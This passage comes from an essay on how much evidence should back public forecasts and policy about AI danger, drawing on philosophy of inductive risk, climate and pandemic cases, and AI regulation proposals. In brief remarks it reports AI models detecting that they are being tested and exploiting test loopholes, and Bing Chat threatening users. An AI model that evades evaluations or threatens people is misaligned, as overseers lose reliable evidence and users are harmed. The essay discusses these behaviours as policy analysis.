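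A forecast with a deadline differs from a scientific finding in two ways. People who hear that a danger has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years need to decide what to do during those years, and the evidence that would settle the matter may not arrive until the danger does. They can also act on the forecast without anyone adding it to a body of accepted results.

It is also unclear what the null hypothesis would be. "No effect" is a reasonable starting assumption for an untested drug, but "AI will not automate its own research within three years" is itself a forecast and needs support just as the opposite forecast does. Someone who treats it as the default favors it, perhaps more than the evidence justifies.

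The two percentages also measure different things. The 0.05 level is how often a test finds an effect when none exists, while a 20 per cent forecast is how likely an event is. Such a forecast is not a result that failed to reach significance, and the evidence for a low probability can be excellent. Several thousand rolls of a fair die, for example, give strong evidence that the chance of a six is about one in six.

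### Who should weigh the harm of a mistake

Rudner's main argument was that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. They accept and reject hypotheses, and since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which Rudner held depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want to be much surer that a drug's toxic ingredient is below a lethal amount than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

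If Rudner is right, using a significance threshold of 0.05 for every study is a value judgment, because it tolerates false positives equally whether the subject is belt buckles or atomic bombs. He thought scientists would be more objective if they stated such judgments openly.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that the harm of error matters but concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, but the harm from wrongly accepting it depends on who is inoculated. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give the physician and the vet the same probability and let each decide.

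Giving a probability is attractive because it lets officials choose measures that fit the risk. The mayor beside the volcano, for example, had thresholds of 2 per cent for a drill, 12 per cent for a second road and 40 per cent for an evacuation. If a volcanologist tells her only that the volcano will erupt, she has reason to empty the town, but if he says nothing, she has no reason even to hold the drill.

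Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. The scientist must therefore still decide how much evidence is enough, this time for the claim about the probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities.

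Both replies have some merit. Having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it, and Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that an idealised reasoner who works with probabilities need not make the value judgments Rudner described. Real forecasters differ from this reasoner because they have to choose a model, stop collecting evidence at some point, round the result and decide that it is fit to publish.

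But even if Rudner is right that every published probability involves a judgment about error, an error in a probability usually does less harm than a wrong "yes" or "no". If the volcanologist says 20 per cent when the evidence supports 15, the mayor will take the same measures. A wrong probability misleads only people whose threshold for acting lies between the number they heard and the number they should have heard, while a wrong "yes" or "no" can mislead nearly everybody. The rejoinder shows that forecasters cannot escape responsibility by giving a number, but not that giving a number is as risky as declaring that the event will happen.

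Isaac Levi defended a position between these two in 1960, in an essay reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984). He held that scientists can accept and reject hypotheses without consulting their own values, because the rules of scientific inference set how much evidence they need. On this view, a researcher who uses the 0.05 level follows her profession's standard and makes no moral judgment of her own.

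Stephen John (2014), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, grants that such standards exist. Statistical software builds them in, and journals are reluctant to publish results that don't meet them. But he points out that pirates might also have a code for which captives to kill. A pirate who follows the code may be a good pirate, but the code is still wrong. Levi's argument may relieve individual scientists of a choice, but the profession still has to justify the standard it has chosen. AI forecasters cannot use even this part of Levi's argument, because they have no settled standard, and Lifland's rule about the 15th and 85th percentiles is one forecaster's suggestion.

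### Responsibility for what listeners do

Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, revived Rudner's argument by starting from the responsibilities everyone has. Price quotes her as saying that we expect people to consider what will happen if they are wrong, which is why we have offences such as reckless driving. She rejected the idea of excusing scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors, because it would hold them to a lower standard than everyone else. Her principle supports warning about an unlikely danger when failing to warn could be terrible, but it equally requires the forecaster to consider the consequences of a false alarm.

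John thinks that Douglas's principle, as it stands, makes scientists answerable for too much. He imagines a government scientist who knows that the evidence is too weak for officials to act on the claim that a pesticide harms bees. She also knows that if she says so, lobbyists will twist her words and announce that the pesticide is safe. It would be odd to conclude that she should overstate the evidence to officials. She is responsible for what her intended audience does in relying on her report, and much less responsible for how others misrepresent it.

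John holds that the morality of a statement depends partly on how listeners will foreseeably take it. Many people will take a scientist's "extremely likely" to mean that something is true, and "unclear" to mean that it is false. By this test, a forecaster is not to blame if a rival quotes only half of a sentence, but is partly responsible if ordinary readers mistake a year in a title for a prediction. That mistake was foreseeable with "AI 2027", so it mattered how prominently the report gave its forecasters' medians.

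*In defence of the value free ideal* (Gregor Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid most of these moral decisions by stating their uncertainty carefully. When the evidence is too weak for a bold claim, they can weaken the claim until the evidence supports it. Betz's model for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. If its experts cannot agree on a probability, they can give a range without one, or an order of magnitude if they cannot agree on a range.

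A forecaster of AI could do the same. "AI will automate its own research within three years" might become "the chance is 20 per cent", then "the chance is between 5 and 40 per cent", and finally "nobody can rule it out". Each version is easier to defend than the one before, but less useful. A mayor told that the chance of an eruption is between 5 and 40 per cent knows she should hold the drill, but not whether the road is worth building. If she hears only that nobody can rule out an eruption, she may not even know whether to hold the drill.

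Betz's method reduces the danger in choosing how much to say, especially where several versions would lead to the same decision. But the speaker still has to choose between saying more, with a higher risk of error, and saying less, with a higher risk of leaving people without what they need. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele similarly concludes that scientists who advise governments cannot, for practical reasons, avoid making value judgments when they communicate their results.

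### One standard for every audience

The best argument for waiting comes from John, who thinks that scientists should use a fixed, high standard of evidence when they speak to the public. He argues that such a standard is useful to people who disagree about what matters, and he doesn't rely on the value of knowledge for its own sake.

He begins with private communication, by which he means speaking to an audience the speaker can identify. A scientist who advises a pesticide regulator knows roughly which decisions the regulator faces and how bad each mistake would be. She can therefore adjust how much evidence she requires before making a claim. If failing to ban a harmful pesticide would be much worse than banning a harmless one, she should require less evidence than she otherwise would before saying that the pesticide is harmful.

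She cannot do this when she publishes. Anyone may read a published claim, including people who will use it for decisions they do not yet face. Even if only British, French and American officials read her article, the same mistake will do different amounts of harm in each country because their farming systems differ. John concludes that nobody can have a duty to fit a public claim to the needs of every listener, because nobody could do so.

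The public also benefits when scientists keep the same standard of evidence. If scientists raised and lowered it according to their own views of the stakes, people would have to investigate each claim to find out how much evidence supported it. A fixed standard also lets voters hold officials to account, because officials who have promised to act on claims that meet the standard cannot easily pretend that a particular claim fell short.

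A fixed standard could still be low, so John also argues that it should be high. He says that for nearly every person and nearly every claim, some amount of evidence would be enough for that person to act on the claim. If scientists assert only what has enough evidence to satisfy the most demanding person, everybody can rely on what they assert. A farmer who fears losing a crop and a conservationist who fears losing the bees can then both accept the same statement, even though one of them would have accepted it on less evidence.

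This is a strong defence of caution in journals. It also explains why the authority of science is worth protecting, because people with opposed interests can use its results without asking whose side the scientist is on. A forecaster who claimed that authority for a guess would weaken trust that other people had built.

John's main example also shows the drawback. Laboratory studies had found that neonicotinoid insecticides harm bees' memory and navigation, but scientists disagreed about how much the chemicals affected wild populations. A British government assessment suggested that they had no effect on bees under normal circumstances, though it could not exclude rare effects. The European Union's food safety agency reviewed the same literature and found significant risks from three of the chemicals. Both used high standards of evidence. When Britain then voted against a European ban, the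 environment minister explained that "our scientific evidence doesn't support it".

John suspects that the minister confused the evidence needed to call the harm scientifically proven with the evidence needed to justify a ban. The evidence may not have been strong enough for the first, but it could still have been strong enough for the second. Jeffrey had made a related point, that scientists could not avoid the conflict between users by adopting the most demanding user's standard, because that choice would be "wrong for all less stringent sets" of values. If scientists speak only when the probability is above 95 per cent, their silence is consistent with anything from 0 to 95 per cent, and someone who should act at 10 per cent learns almost nothing from it.

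John accepts much of this. He says scientists may also have a duty to "speak out" about claims strong enough for some people to act on, but not for everybody. A scientist might say one thing to officials in Brussels, another in a journal and a third in a newspaper. He warns that this is morally awkward, because people take the newspaper article seriously partly because they respect the journal's standards, which the article does not meet.

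### Does the high standard forbid an openly stated 20 per cent?

Whether forecasters should wait for strong evidence depends on what they assert. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will automate its own research within three years, the claim that it will do so doesn't meet a high standard of evidence.

The statement "The chance is 20 per cent" may or may not follow John's rule, depending on the evidence behind it. A weather service can check thousands of its past forecasts, and if rain has followed about a fifth of those that gave a 20 per cent chance, it has strong evidence that its numbers are reliable. Nobody has a comparable record for the arrival of transformative AI, and informed people disagree widely about it, so a forecaster who presented a 20 per cent chance of it as an established scientific result would be breaking the rule.

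A statement such as "I put the chance at 20 per cent, and other informed people give much lower or much higher figures" easily meets John's standard. It reports what certain people believe, which even a reader who distrusts the forecaster can check and accept, and it doesn't encourage listeners to treat the estimate as settled. John's argument therefore restricts how a forecaster may present an early date, but it does not require the forecaster to stay silent until that date is more likely than not.

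His premise that audiences differ even supports giving the number. A speaker cannot know everyone's threshold, and any moment she chooses for a plain warning will be too early for some listeners and too late for others. Giving a probability avoids this problem, as Richardson found with rain forecasts.

The remaining argument for silence is that people may misunderstand the number, with some taking 20 per cent to mean that the danger is coming and others that it isn't. John gives good reasons to expect people to misunderstand phrases such as "extremely likely" in this way, but no measurements of how often they do. If nearly everybody rounded 20 per cent up to certainty or down to zero, publishing it would be little better than a plain yes or no. But if most people roughly understood it, a strict rule of silence would keep useful information from them to protect the rest.

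The risk of borrowing authority depends on who is speaking. A small forecasting group that publishes on its own website relies mostly on its own reputation. A professor who gives the same estimate under a university's name also relies on the university's reputation, and should take more care to say that the figure is a personal judgment. A national academy of science has the strongest reason to withhold its own estimate, though it could still publish a survey of what its members think.

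### Reticence about sea-level rise

The climatologist James Hansen, then at NASA, argued in his 2007 article *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that scientists' reluctance to go beyond firm evidence was keeping the public from hearing how far the seas might rise. That same year, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out future rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, because researchers did not understand them well enough to estimate their size. The panel disclosed the omission, but anyone who remembered only the range would have missed it.

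Hansen thought the missing part could be the largest. In his illustration, melting ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and this contribution doubles every decade, so the total passes 5 metres by 2095. He conceded that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time, but he was confident that it gave a better idea of the danger than a steady rate of melting. He also argued that waiting was itself dangerous, because ice sheets respond slowly at first and their melting may later be impossible to stop.

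So far, the evidence supports Hansen's complaint better than his illustration of a 5-metre rise. In 2021, the IPCC's likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 ran from about 0.3 metres with very low emissions to about 1 metre with very high ones. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres in the worst case, which is well above the 2007 range but well below 5 metres. In doing so, it showed that a cautious scientific body can report an unlikely outcome without predicting it.

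For their 2013 article *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with what happened later. They concluded that the IPCC's reports on physical science had underestimated some key changes and overestimated such changes less often. They also examined how scientists had treated the possible loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggested that scientists value restraint and dispassion so highly that they lean towards the less alarming estimate.

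Their evidence is limited because they discussed selected cases, not a random sample of projections, and they acknowledged that some projections had been too high. An estimate can also turn out too low for reasons other than reticence. A model that leaves out a process that speeds up melting will underestimate the rise even if the scientists who use it report everything they believe. Showing reticence directly would require comparing what scientists published with what they thought in private, which the later observations cannot reveal.

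The IPCC has also made the opposite mistake. Its 2007 assessment said the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim taken from a source that had not been peer reviewed. The claim was badly wrong, and the controversy damaged trust in a report that was mostly sound. A high standard for the panel's own conclusions would have kept the claim out, while still allowing a clearly labelled statement that some glaciologists feared a much larger rise in sea level than the panel could estimate.

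### The first weeks of the pandemic

Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the drafts of "AI 2027", discussed a faster-moving case in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He asked why much of the American press had played down the coronavirus in the weeks when preparation could have helped most. Alexander thought the common explanation, that journalists and the experts they relied on had predicted badly, let them off too easily, because predicting well had been very hard.

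On 20 February 2020, the forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate gave only a 3 per cent chance that there would be at least 200,000 cases a month later, but there were. The American stock market had reached a record high on 12 February and did not really collapse until mid-March. Alexander reasoned that if these were the best forecasts available, it made little sense to blame reporters for not doing better. He blamed them instead for going from "this probably won't be a disaster" to "there is nothing to worry about".

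He illustrated the difference with a survey he had run on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Some of its users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, hoping a future civilisation would revive them. Frequent users of the forum, many of whom had signed up, put the chance of success at 12 per cent. A comparison group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15 per cent. Those who signed up were no more optimistic than the others, but they thought a small chance of a very long life was worth the price.

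Alexander wrote that, by the same reasoning, a journalist who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that would devastate the world economy should have put that in the headline. He asked reporters to find out how confident epidemiologists were, not to overrule them. A journalist at UnHerd, who said the essay had made him think about his own work, compared such a risk to Russian roulette, which people refuse to play even though they would probably survive.

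Alexander traced the advice against face masks to a similar habit. Medicine has good reason to demand randomised trials, since treatments that seemed like common sense have killed people. But there were few good trials of masks, and health officials treated the lack of proof as evidence that masks did not work. He cited a joke article in a medical journal pointing out that no randomised trial had shown that parachutes save people who jump from aeroplanes. He guessed that masks had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of helping, which he thought was plenty for something so cheap.

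The essay is persuasive about the reasoning but gives less evidence about what people believed. Alexander did not know what probability the experts had in mind, and his 10 per cent is a supposition. The 3 per cent he quotes was the chance of a particular number of cases by a particular date, not the chance of a pandemic. His examples of bad coverage come from a list that a news site compiled after the event, so they are poor evidence of how common such mistakes were.

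Alexander addresses the objection that warnings look wise only because the pandemic came. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci urged people to prepare for the coronavirus in February 2020, but in 2014 she had similarly warned about Ebola, quoting an official projection of a million cases by the end of that year. There were about 30,000. He thinks she was right both times, because she said each outbreak might become a disaster and people should therefore prepare. Warnings like hers may also have helped contain Ebola.

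The journalist Kelsey Piper went further in separating the forecast from the advice. On 6 February 2020, she wrote that the outbreak probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still could, and that the situation was far too uncertain to tell people not to worry. She then wrote an article urging readers to stock up on food and other essentials. Her "probably not" was wrong as a prediction, but readers who followed her advice would have been ready. This is about the closest example on record of a public warning that openly gave the danger less than an even chance and proved useful.

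Much of the coverage that Alexander criticised offered reassurance rather than staying silent. One outlet asked whether the virus would cause a deadly pandemic and answered "No" without strong evidence. Requiring strong evidence for reassurance as well as for alarm would have ruled out that answer. Forecasters who think the evidence is too weak to support a public estimate of one in five have the same reason not to tell people that AI of this kind is decades away.

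## What policymakers can do with partial evidence

Partial evidence changes the probability of a danger without establishing that it will occur. Governments often have only this kind of evidence when they make decisions about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which recommends no particular policy.

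The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), named only the danger that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The word "entrench" adds the danger that such measures become hard to remove. A useless measure does limited harm if officials can drop it a year later, and much more if they cannot. The dilemma is therefore most serious for measures that are hard to undo, and fairly mild for cheap ones that a government can cancel at any time.

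Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems have become harder to test reliably before release because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Some companies have already acted on partial evidence. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the companies had not shown that the models would do so. They considered the possibility serious enough to add safeguards, but still released the models.

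### How a demand for proof can hold back evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates at all may never get that evidence.

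They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on how it had arisen, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to make openly hateful statements about a group, but the model may still make subtler associations that are harder to detect. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens. *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

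The lack of precedent matters most for an early danger from AI, because the absence of a catastrophe from today's systems is weak evidence about systems that may be far more capable in two years. Biased evidence is a reason to distrust a low estimate, but it doesn't justify adopting a high one. Estimates can also be biased upward if, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, the field attracts people who already worry about AI.

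Casper and colleagues support their argument with the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor was still telling Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute connected rising carbon dioxide with melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly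 described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

These histories show that an industry can use the demand for proof as a delaying tactic, but they are a poor guide to how much evidence is enough. The evidence about smoking was strong by 1964, so the failure to act on it was not a failure to act on partial evidence. Both dangers also proved real, and people who ask for more evidence about an imaginary danger use much the same words. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI companies. The lesson that does carry over to AI is that if a company knows more about a danger than the government does, a government that waits for public evidence lets the company decide how long the wait will last.

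### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

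They list 15 goals for such rules. One is registration, which would require developers to tell the government about their most advanced systems, including those they do not plan to release. This is important for a danger that begins with AI automating its own research, since a company could use such a system internally for months before selling it. Another is independent risk assessment, in which outside experts would test a system and report their access, methods and findings so that readers could judge how thorough the tests were. Developers would also have to report serious incidents promptly, which might have produced the missing account of Bing Chat. The law would also forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report violations, and would give employees incentives to come forward.

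Most of the 15 goals involve documentation. Casper and colleagues do not expect companies to provide it unprompted, because lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that must keep such records can no longer protect itself by not writing things down. Casper and colleagues found in February 2025 that none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the United States, China and the European Union, fully required independent risk assessments.

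Casper and colleagues describe the downside of registration as practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is convincing for registration but less so for the whole list of process measures, which vary widely in how much they burden companies. Requiring outside experts to finish an assessment before a release delays the product, and may in practice stop it if they find a problem.

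Casper and colleagues were partly responding to a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The article called for risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Five of its 17 authors, including the computer scientists Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, also worked on the California report, which Newsom had requested the same month he issued his veto.

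In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, tests that try to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, alongside harms that people have already observed. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They also ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible.

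The three groups differ on disclosure mainly in urgency. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article asked policymakers to investigate transparency requirements. The California report treats a duty to publish information as the starting point, and Casper and colleagues want governments to impose such duties now, regardless of the evidence about any particular risk. The 2024 article requires the strongest evidence for restrictive rules. Bommasani and colleagues set no threshold, but they think well-designed rules can do good when they are matched to harms that scientists have validated or that people "widely" hypothesise. Wide hypothesis is a much lower standard than scientific validation. Nobody in this exchange says how probable a danger has to be before a government may restrict development.

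### What each kind of measure needs

A government can refine the division of rules into process and substance by asking what a measure will cost if the danger does not come, and how easily it can undo the measure. The table below orders five kinds of measure roughly from the cheapest and most reversible to the most expensive and least reversible. The standards in the last column are judgments based on the cost–loss rule.

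| Measure | Example | Loss if the danger does not come | Ease of undoing it | Evidence it could reasonably need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A public institute tracks how much AI speeds up AI research | Salaries and computing time | Easy | A plausible route to harm that informed people cannot rule out |
| Disclosure | Developers register advanced systems and report incidents | Paperwork and some commercial secrecy | Fairly easy, though published information stays public | The same, and some reason to think that companies know more than officials |
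| Contingency plans | Officials agree who can order a data centre to disconnect, and practise it | Staff time and some equipment | Easy | A chance of at least a few per cent |
| Conditional commitments | A law restricts training if specified test results appear | Little, unless the condition is met by mistake | Fairly easy until the restriction begins | Little evidence that the danger is near, but good evidence that the condition would reveal it |
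| Limits on development | A cap on the size of training runs | Delayed benefits, enforcement, and advantages for rivals outside the cap | Often difficult | A probability above the threshold on most credible estimates, and an equally careful estimate of side effects |

How much evidence a measure needs also depends on its design. A six-month cap that lapses unless the legislature renews it needs less evidence than a permanent one. But the government cannot fully reverse even a temporary cap, because researchers may leave and competitors may move ahead while it lasts. The danger may also be irreversible, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a measure that would prevent it.

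Environmental and food law already allows provisional measures based on partial evidence. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee collects the relevant passages. Under the European Union's 2002 food safety regulation, authorities that have identified a possible harm may adopt provisional measures while they wait for a fuller assessment. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health contain a similar provision. Gee argues that how strong the evidence must be should depend on the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting in each case, and on who would bear them. This is sensible, but it gives officials a lot of discretion, and an official who dislikes a measure can always ask for more evidence.

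Conditional commitments are the least familiar of the five measures, but AI companies already use a voluntary version. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. Anthropic, for example, had said in advance which abilities would require stricter safeguards, including the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical or biological weapons. In February 2025 it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need those safeguards. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. With a commitment like this, people who disagree about when a danger will come can still agree on what to do if signs of it appear. But a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment that becomes inconvenient,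 which is a reason to put the most important ones into law.

Somebody must also decide whether the condition that triggers a law has been met. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI researchers have no established process for reaching scientific consensus on policy questions, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, create one. Until such a process exists, a law with a trigger should name the body that will decide. Otherwise the companies and the regulator will argue about the test results when they have the least time to do so.

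### An example at 20 per cent

Suppose a government accepts that there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will automate its own research within three years and that serious harm will follow unless somebody intervenes. The values below are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the danger cannot arrive in the first year and that a false alarm does not damage the government's credibility.

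A contingency plan costs 2 units and would reduce the harm by 30 units. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the plan's expected benefit is 0.2 × 30, or 6 units, so the government should adopt it. A limit on the largest training runs costs 40 units and would prevent 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 20 units, so it would be worth imposing only if the chance were above 40 per cent.

Monitoring costs 1 unit and prevents nothing by itself, but it may show whether the limit is needed. Suppose it has a one in four chance of giving a bad result after a year, which would raise the probability of the danger to 50 per cent. Otherwise it gives a reassuring result, which would lower it to 10 per cent. After a bad result, the limit has an expected benefit of 50 units and a cost of 40, for a gain of 10. Since this happens one time in four, monitoring is worth 2.5 units today.

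This calculation assumes that the limit can begin promptly. If the legislature starts drafting a law only after the bad result and takes another year, the limit might prevent only 80 units of harm. Its expected benefit would then be 40 units, which is no more than its cost, so the government would have gained nothing from the monitoring it paid for. A conditional law passed in advance avoids this delay.

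| Decision at 20 per cent | Expected gain before the measure's own cost | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the contingency plan | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Impose the limit now | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Monitor, with a conditional law in place | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Monitor, and draft a law only after a bad result | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The quality of the monitoring also matters. If its results could move the estimate only to 30 or 10 per cent, with equal chances, the estimate would stay below 40 per cent and the government would never impose the limit. Tests that AI models can recognise and evade may be uninformative in this way. A government that relies on a conditional law should therefore spend a good deal on making the tests harder to evade.

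An immediate limit can be right at a probability of 20 per cent if the example's values are changed. If the limit would prevent 300 units of harm, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 13 per cent. Waiting a year for the monitoring result would still be slightly better, but only because the example assumes that the danger cannot arrive during that year. If the 20 per cent included a 5 per cent chance of the danger arriving in the first year, the government would do better to impose the limit at once. The example supports preparing early and restricting later, unless the restriction would prevent an exceptionally large harm or there may be no time to wait for more evidence.

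### The case against early rules

Opponents of early regulation can point out that rules outlast the evidence behind them, and the history of tobacco regulation supports them on this point. The first American rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking might be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for this mild wording, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that weak federal regulation pre-empted stronger efforts by the states. South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones. A warning label is a process rule, so even an inexpensive rule about information can obstruct stronger regulation.

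Early rules can also burden newcomers. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half the budget of a start-up with $4 million. The largest companies may then welcome regulation because it protects them from competitors. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour established companies.

A more serious objection is that early rules may address the wrong danger. Many proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Since the first such proposals, developers have found ways to improve a model considerably after its initial training, partly by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. They can also reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. A rule based only on the size of the training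 run could therefore miss a dangerous model and burden a harmless one. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk. They defend using it for registration requirements, but think that rules preventing a release would need a careful cost-benefit analysis.

These objections are strong against permanent limits aimed at one danger, but weaker against monitoring and contingency plans, which place little burden on newcomers and can help with unforeseen dangers. A government can also reduce the problems by exempting small developers, giving each rule an expiry date and letting the regulator change the thresholds. It should avoid pre-empting stricter rules elsewhere unless its own are strong enough to replace them.

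Waiting can also make problems harder to fix. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers built its early protocols for a small group of users who trusted one another. Researchers had documented hundreds of computer crimes by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but many of the weaknesses remained, and they became much more difficult to correct once businesses everywhere depended on the network.

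The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who pays them, while the costs of failing to act tend to come later and to be spread less clearly. Politicians who respond to complaints will therefore often hear more about an unnecessary rule than about a missing one, at least until a disaster occurs.

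### How many precautions were false alarms

If governments often regulated dangers that turned out not to exist, that would be a good reason to demand stronger evidence. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this had happened. While preparing the first volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from a few books and articles, several by critics of environmental regulation.

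A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner defined high confidence as at least 67 per cent. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. The American government encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and was slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills dangerous microbes. The fourth case was a mass vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976.

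About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation and measures that reduced one risk while increasing another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions.

The study is good evidence that critics of regulation had exaggerated their list, but it does not show how often precautions are unnecessary. The authors confirmed four of the 88 alleged false alarms. Finding the rate for precautions in general would require a random sample of precautionary measures, including those nobody had criticised. The four cases also cannot be compared with the late responses in the rest of the two volumes, because the editors chose those cases as examples of ignored warnings.

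The strict definition also keeps the count of false alarms low. Scientists find it hard to prove that something is harmless, particularly after a ban has ended most people's exposure to it. If regulators had acted in all of the 29 or so disputed cases, and half of the suspected risks proved not to exist, the count would rise from 4 to about 19, or more than a fifth of the list. The count also depends heavily on judgment, as the case of nuclear power shows. Critics had argued that fear of accidents unjustifiably halted the construction of American plants. Hansen and Tickner did not count this as a false alarm, partly because nuclear power was expensive and produced radioactive waste. They rightly note that utilities were already cancelling and delaying plants for financial reasons, but high costs do not show that the fear of accidents was justified.

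For anyone deciding whether to warn the public, the most important omission from the figure of four out of 88 is alarms that did not lead to regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a connection between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies later found no such connection. Health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout, so the case did not count as a regulatory false alarm, but many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated for a time. A public warning can therefore do harm even if no government acts on it, and the figure leaves out all such harm.

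The swine flu campaign shows how a government can respond to partial evidence. In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and officials believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. The White House budget office asked how likely swine flu was to return, how serious it would be, and whether scientists fully agreed with the proposed response. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died as an unintended result of the campaign.

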